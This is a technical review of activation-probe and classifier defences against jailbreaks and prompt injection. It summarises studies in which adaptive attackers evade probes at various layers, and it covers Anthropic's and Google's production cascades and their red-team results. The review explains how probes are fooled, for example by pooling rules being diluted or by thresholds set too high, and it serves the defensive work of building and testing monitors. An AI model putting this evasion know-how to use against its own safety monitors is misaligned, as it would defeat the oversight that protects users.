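
An attacker who didn't know about the layer-16 probe would have done about as well as one attacking it directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested every defence on 800 final prompts, 100 from each of eight searches, one against each defence and one against the undefended model. The layer-16 probe blocked 30 of the 800 and the layer-8 probe blocked none. Of the 100 prompts tuned only against the undefended model, 76 succeeded with no defence and 75 with the layer-16 probe in place.

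A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, tried a median of only 24 candidates per request. It succeeded on 22% of requests with no defence and 21% with either probe. The guard model had kept the first attacker to 3%, but the second got past it 19% of the time. A detector's result against one attacker is therefore a poor guide to its result against another, even one that tries far fewer candidates.

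### Why two failed probes looked better together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the two probes as a pair that blocks a prompt if either probe flags it. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the pair and 73% of the time against the layer-16 probe alone. The two-point difference could easily be chance, and there is no sign that adding the early-layer probe helped.

When each probe was attacked separately, attacks succeeded against both on 67% of requests, six points below 73%. A builder who tested the probes this way would have expected an improvement. The gap may reflect chance, though, because attacks are partly random and a request that one run breaks may survive the next.

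Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each of two runs, and the outcomes have a correlation of φ. The probability that both succeed is

p² + φp(1 − p)

On the undefended model, p was 0.74 and φ was 0.62, which gives 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67. Two runs against no defence would therefore produce the same 67%, so the apparent benefit of combining the probes came from the randomness of the attack.

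### The threshold on other harmless prompts

Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but the layer-16 probe already had too many false positives. It blocked about 1% of the general instructions, but 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, which are matched to the harmful ones. It also blocked 15% of a separate set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The layer-8 probe blocked 7% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 1% of the separate set, but missed most of the harmful prompts.

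The layer-16 threshold would have had to be more than five points lower to block even the highest-scoring adapted prompt. Lowering it that far would have blocked only one prompt out of 300 and raised the false positive rate, which was already 26%.

### Blocked attacks that would have failed anyway

On Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, the middle probe seemed to do better. In one run it blocked 48 of the 100 attacked prompts. It blocked 93% on the ready-made attack, so a builder who tested only that attack would have overestimated the probe.

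The attacker found a prompt that passed the probe for 52 requests, but found none within its budget for the 48 counted as blocked. The attack on the undefended model had succeeded on only one of those 48, so the probe was mostly blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

Attacks succeeded 30% of the time with the probe in place and 15% of the time without it. This doesn't show that the probe helped the attacker, because the attack on the probe started from the prompts that the attack on the undefended model had produced and then searched further. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same total amount of searching.

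### Attacks on deeper and multi-layer detectors

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a prompt injection probe at layer 24 of 36 (67%) in Qwen3-4B, on the border between the middle and late layers. An attacker with full access to the model and detector cut the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false positive rate, while the model still followed the injected instructions. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test a probe in the last third of either model they studied.

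A separate text classifier's recall barely changed on the same prompts, falling from 62.5% to 60.0%. The attacker wasn't trying to fool this classifier, so the result doesn't show that it is more robust, but it does suggest that adding a second detector of a different kind would make the attacker's task harder. The recall figures are all consistent with a test set of only 40 prompts. If that was the size, the probe's true recall under attack could be between about 33% and 62%, still far below 100%.

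Monitoring several layers doesn't prevent evasion if the attacker can target all of them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested HiddenDetect, which compares activations at several layers with a reference vector. An attacker who knew the method got harmful answers without triggering the detector on 78% of attempts with Llama-2 and 90% with Vicuna. The paper proposes a competing detector, so its tests may be biased against earlier ones, but a slightly unfair comparison is unlikely to explain HiddenDetect's near-zero recall.

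There is little usable evidence about the very first layers. The one encouraging result, in which a layer-1 probe detected 65% of probe-aware attacks, comes from Mitra's study, which used faulty evaluation code.

### BASIS

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector for prompt injection that reads attention instead of the residual stream. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, and each head divides its attention among the tokens of the prompt. For every head in every layer, BASIS looks at the prompt's last token and calculates

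ρ = I/(I + D)

where I is the share of attention on the developer's instructions and D is the share on the outside data. If a head puts 0.3 on the instructions and 0.1 on the data, with the rest on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. If an injection reverses those two shares, ρ falls to 0.25.

Two linear probes take these ratios as input. The existence probe detects whether the data contains an injection, and the breach probe predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so that an injection the model would ignore doesn't stop it from doing its real task.

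Both probes can use any layer, but training sets most of their weights to zero. In Mistral-Nemo, on a summarisation task, the existence probe kept 7 heads, mostly in shallow layers, and the breach probe kept 149, mostly in middle and deep ones. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the most informative head for one task was at layer 18 for the existence probe and layer 29 for the breach probe. In both examples, the sign that the model will obey an injection comes later than the sign that an injection is present, though the latter can appear as late as the middle layers.

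The adaptive test used Qwen3-8B on one task with one set of instructions. The attacker could see the probes' scores. Qin and colleagues tried two attack methods against each probe, with 50 prompts for each pairing of probe and method. The ordinary attacks in the first row include 500 prompts.

| Attacker's target | Attack success without BASIS | Successful attacks blocked | Attack success with BASIS |
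|---|---|---|---|
| Neither probe (ordinary attacks) | 10% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Breach probe, first method | 90% | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Breach probe, second method | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Existence probe, first method | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Existence probe, second method | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the 40-fold rise in the worst case, from 0.6% to 24%, comes from stronger attacks. Without BASIS, 90% of the adapted attacks would have worked, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. Among the attacks that would have worked, the share BASIS missed rose about four and a half times, from 6% to 27%. The 27% is based on 12 misses out of 45, so the true rate could be from 16% to 41%.

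These results are much better than those for Vicuna's probes, but they don't show that late layers are more robust. The only successful attack was on the breach probe, which relies more on deeper layers. Neither method worked on the existence probe, even though fooling either probe is enough to get past BASIS. The two probes also differ in what they detect and in how many heads they read, so depth may not explain the different outcomes.

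BASIS also can't be applied directly to ordinary harmful requests. It depends on separating the developer's instructions from untrusted data, and these requests don't involve instructions hidden in data.

### Pooling and thresholds under attack

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a recurrent update instead of attention. They chose the layer by its AUROC on held-out prompts and probed the block's output before the model added it to the residual stream. The probe's results varied widely with its pooling rule and threshold.

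The attacker could see the detector's scores and tried up to 9,600 candidates to find a single attack that would work on many harmful requests. The original detector averaged over all tokens and flagged any prompt that scored above zero. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95%. The table shows how other versions did against the same attack.

| Pooling rule | Threshold | Attacked prompts detected |
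|---|---|---|
| Mean | Default | 0% |
| Mean | Set for 1% false positives | 100% |
| Softmax | Set for 1% false positives | 100% |
| Maximum | Set for 1% false positives | 100% |

The attack lowered the median score under mean pooling from 7.8 to −7.7. The default threshold of zero was too high, but a threshold set on harmless prompts still caught every attack because those prompts scored much lower, at about −24. Vicuna's layer-16 probe couldn't be fixed this way because its threshold was already set on harmless prompts.

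Softmax pooling kept the median score near 46 with or without the attack. Low enough scores on the rest of the prompt pull down an average, but they don't change a maximum as long as one harmful token keeps its score. The attacker also failed to beat softmax pooling in 200 rounds of targeting it directly.

This result is a good reason to test softmax or maximum pooling, but the attacker in this experiment couldn't change the harmful request. Its tokens kept their high scores, so pooling rules that rely on the highest scores were almost certain to hold up. The result may not hold for attackers who rewrite the request, and single alarming words are still a problem for maximum pooling.

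Bosco and Srinivasan had less success with Mistral-7B, a transformer. Their defence there uses probes to decide when to strengthen the model's refusal signal. Over three runs of 100 prompts, an attacker with access to the whole system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%, close to the 17.7% that ordinary attacks achieved with no defence. Attack success was only 2.3% when the stronger refusal signal was left on for every prompt, so the attacker had beaten the probes rather than the part of the defence that they triggered.

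### What small, old models can show

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B date from 2023 and are far smaller and less capable than current frontier models, but their results can still disprove a general claim. Vicuna's layer-16 probe shows that a high AUROC and 89% recall on plain prompts don't guarantee any protection under attack. Combining separate test results and counting blocked attacks that would have failed anyway are measurement mistakes that would mislead a builder working with a model of any size.

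The rates probably won't carry over to current models. Vicuna resisted so little that the attacker could concentrate on the probe. An attacker facing a current model usually has to get past stronger refusal training and the probe at once, as with Llama-2. Larger models may also represent harm in a way that is harder to disguise, though none of these tests shows that.

Attackers have improved too. The language model that got past the guard 19% of the time needed only a couple of dozen tries per request, and a current model would probably be a stronger attacker. Even 720 candidates per request is not many for someone who can automate the work.

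*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested injection probes on six models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. The probes were tested in applications they hadn't been trained on, against attacks that weren't adapted to them. The earliest layers did worst. The middle layer had the highest AUROC in three models, was 0.04 below the best layer in two, and was 0.08 below it in Qwen3.5, where early layers did best. This supports starting with a middle layer in current models, but it is little evidence of which layer would hold up against an attacker who knows the probe. The closest tests of that situation in deployed systems are Anthropic's red-teaming and Google's automated attacks.

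### Attacking the candidate layers

The published tests can't tell a builder which layer of a new model will hold up best, so it is worth attacking the few layers that remain after the sweep and the checks for wording and topic:

1. Attack the model with no probe, at least three times, and keep the prompts that produce harmful answers.
2. Run every candidate probe on those prompts, at the threshold it would use in deployment. This takes little extra work and would have exposed the failure of Vicuna's layer-16 probe.
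3. Attack each remaining probe directly, starting from the same prompts and with the same budget. Continue the attack on the undefended model for just as long.
4. Compare how often the attacker gets a harmful answer with each probe and with none, and check the false positive rate on several kinds of harmless prompt.
5. Add some of the successful attacks to the training data, along with harmless prompts in the same formats. Then retrain and attack again from scratch.

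Small differences in attack success shouldn't decide which layer to monitor. With 100 requests and an attack success rate near 70%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so two layers could differ by 10 points by chance. If probes fail at every layer, adding a different kind of detector is a better use of effort than moving the probe again. The builder should attack the combined system before relying on it.

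## What Anthropic and Google chose for their classifiers

Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude, while the probes in Google's study read a single layer halfway through Gemini. Both teams published their results in January 2026. Their scores aren't comparable because the detectors do such different jobs, and neither team tested its choice of layers against attackers trying to evade detection.

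### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe concatenates the activations from all layers and scores every token of the exchange, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Scoring every token creates a problem in training, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since one of the two exchanges is labeled "harmful".

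The researchers made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also gave each position t its own weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the averaged raw score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is a constant, which they set to 1.

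If an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −2 and +3, their weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. When the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can learn to score the opening as harmless. When the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a mistake with nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. This weighting suits a detector that can end an answer with a single false alarm.

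Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. In deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

### Anthropic's layer comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) had tried to get weapons information. They left out red-teamers whose exchanges had gone into the training data. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the detector never flagged the exchange. They set the thresholds so that each detector refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

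With all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. With fewer layers, it was consistently higher.

This is the best published evidence for reading many layers. The classifier stayed linear, so a more complex classifier can't explain the improvement. The false positive rate was also as low as a real service needs. *SingProbe Technical Report* found almost no gain from extra layers in detecting harm, but it compared AUROCs, which can hide differences at low false positive rates.

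The comparison doesn't resolve the usual doubts about multi-layer detectors. The paper's text doesn't explain how the researchers picked the smaller sets of layers, and the extra inputs may help whichever layers they come from. More importantly, the researchers tested a fixed set of jailbreaks. An attacker who adapted to the probe might erase the advantage of the extra layers or widen it.

At the same threshold, the all-layer probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one, a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science requests. WildChat consists of general conversations, so a 0.1% refusal rate there doesn't guarantee a low rate for chemists and biologists.

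### The full cascade

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe reads that model's activations, presumably from all layers, since that is the researchers' default. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The final score combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

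If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, scoring conversations without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

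The table compares this system with Anthropic's three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
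| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the cascade would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Most of that compute goes to the second stage. The updated Haiku classifier used about a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier, or 50 on the table's scale. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would use 2.75 of the total 3.5. The choice of layers therefore affects compute mainly by changing how many exchanges the probe escalates. If the probe escalated 11% instead, the total would rise to about 6.25.

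The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. One vulnerability is too few to show that this is the strongest result for robustness, as Cunningham and colleagues call it. At the single exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover an average of 1.75 vulnerabilities, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, the chance of uncovering one or none would be 12%. The bounty rules and half of the target questions also changed between the tests. It is safer to conclude that the new system is about as robust as the two before it and uses far less compute.

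These attackers did adapt, but to the probe and the classifier together. Nobody red-teamed the same cascade with a single-layer probe, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole design than for the choice to read every layer.

Anthropic also argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That claim calls for caution, because every adapted prompt in the attacks on Vicuna got past the probes. Much of the resistance to attacks in Anthropic's system may come from combining the probe with a second classifier.

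### Google's single-layer probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests. The probes read activations only from the prompt and only from the layer halfway through the model. Google kept this layer fixed and varied nearly everything else, so the study can't show whether another layer would do better.

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The test data had nine groups of prompts, including ordinary coding requests, harmless security questions, attacks spread over several turns, and prompts close to a million tokens long. The training set had only 3,175 examples and no long prompts.

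Google's main measure, test error, is a weighted average of the error rates in the nine groups, so a 3% test error doesn't mean that the detector gets 3% of prompts wrong. False alarms have a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic and 2 on harmless security prompts, and missed attacks have a weight of 5. Of the six detectors in the table, the selected probe is the one Google used for its further experiments, and the last is Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt.

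| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Automated red-teaming prompts missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
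| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The published test errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 12.3% for the mean linear probe, 8.5% for the running-average linear probe and 4.2% for the selected probe. The selected probe is well ahead with either weight, but the order of the two linear probes reverses. The individual error rates are more useful to someone building a detector than the combined figure.

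### How pooling changed the results

The mean linear probe misses almost every long attack because harmless text dilutes its average. A 100-token request makes up only 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest running average instead cut misses on long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. But the running average has more chances to peak at random in a longer prompt, and false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. The same probe also flagged about three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

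The selected probe is a compromise. It works in three steps:

1. A small neural network transforms the activation of each token.
2. Within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens, the probe takes an average of the token scores, with learned weights that emphasise the most relevant ones.
3. The highest window average becomes the score for the prompt.

A short attack can still stand out in a long prompt, while a single odd token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum.

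Pooling doesn't explain the whole improvement from 6.18% to 2.64%, because the selected probe also uses the neural network. Google's linear probes may also have been weaker than necessary. On public datasets, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.815, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.951. Google's researchers think their linear probe did worse because they had tuned their training set-up for larger probes.

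The attention probe is a fairer comparison because it has the same kind of network and learned weights as the selected probe, but averages over the whole prompt instead of short windows. It missed 87.9% of long attacks, while the selected probe missed 3.0%. The pooling rule can therefore determine whether a detector works on long prompts.

Ordinary attention did slightly better than the windowed, max-style version on the public datasets, where test prompts resembled training prompts. A builder who expects only short prompts might reasonably choose ordinary attention.

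Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The random seed mattered much less than the design. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the gap between the mean linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points with typical seeds.

### Google's red-teaming and cascade

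The selected probe missed 42% of the automated red-teaming prompts but only 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreak methods. For the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and a second automated check confirmed that Gemini's response was still harmful. As with the probe on Llama-2-7B, testing only on old jailbreaks would have overstated how well the probe detects attacks. Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges were probably a harder test than public jailbreaks because human attackers wrote them for a bounty, but they were also fixed before the comparison.

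Although Google calls its test "adaptive red teaming", the final version gave the attacker only one attempt at each prompt. In an earlier version, the attacker could revise a prompt after learning whether it had got past the detector. The researchers dropped the revisions because fresh first attempts succeeded more often. A more capable attacker could probably make better use of the feedback, so the 42% is more likely to understate than overstate the risk from a determined attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also acknowledges that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

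Google's cascade gives the probe more authority than Anthropic's does. The probe passes prompts with low scores and flags prompts with very high ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower test error than using either detector alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

These gains are uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers picked the best settings from the test results. The probe can also flag prompts without a second check, which makes its false positives more serious. At its single threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The cascade's upper threshold would need to be much stricter than that.

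### Why the two teams chose differently

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | All, joined into one vector | One, halfway through the model |
| Kind of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the probe reads | Prompt and answer, as the model writes | Prompt only |
| Classifier | Linear | Small neural network with attention |
| Length of test material | Up to 20,000 tokens | Up to about a million tokens |
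| Main measure | Attack success at 0.1% refusals on WildChat | Weighted average of nine error rates |
| Activations during training | Recomputed each time | Stored on disk |

The last row explains much of the difference. Google's researchers store activations so that they can try new probe designs quickly. Storing them is manageable with a single layer. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, generate and test about 2,500 designs. The best one performed about as well as the selected probe.

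Storing activations from every layer would be far harder. Gemini's dimensions aren't public, but in Gemma 3 27B, activations for a million-token prompt would take up 10.8 gigabytes at one layer and 667 gigabytes at all 62. Anthropic's researchers avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training, which they found faster than moving them in and out of storage. They test several probes on each recomputed batch.

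This is a reason to prefer one layer during development, but not evidence that one layer detects harm better. Google's researchers didn't test an all-layer probe, which they list as a limitation of their study. Anthropic's comparison covers exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how an all-layer probe would handle the long prompts on which several of Google's designs failed.

Both teams found that smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens helps. Anthropic used a window of 16 tokens and Google used 10. Google copied its linear running-average probe from an earlier Anthropic design, which lacked the weighted loss that Anthropic added later. Google's probe raised many false alarms, but Anthropic's current probe may not have the same problem. A builder could also combine the two teams' methods, using Google's pooling with activations from several layers or Anthropic's loss with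 activations from one.

To settle the question, someone would have to train a one-layer and an all-layer probe on the same data, with the same pooling and false positive rate, and have attackers put equal effort into evading each. Until then, Anthropic's result is a good reason to include an all-layer probe in the comparison when the serving software can supply the activations. Google's result is another reason to choose the pooling rule first, especially if prompts are long.

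### Anthropic's classifiers later in 2026

Anthropic kept the same overall design for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The probe and the model together determine whether to block the exchange. The card doesn't list the layers the probe reads. Anthropic gave extra weight in the training data to long agentic tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

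A false alarm does less damage in this system because Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. By default, though, developers who use the model directly have flagged requests blocked. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models, accepting that it would block more harmless requests. A builder with a similar fallback can compare layers at a false positive rate above 0.1%.

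Several groups attacked the safeguards:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably complete long tasks.
- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with the same second classifier and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data for that model.
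- Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could retry after a block, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

These results are encouraging for the two-stage design, though the bounty's participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The attackers targeted the whole system, as with Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't favour any particular choice of layers.

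The definition of harm can also change after release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards target the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. After such a change, a builder has to relabel some training prompts, and a layer that separated the old classes well may not be the best one for separating the new classes.
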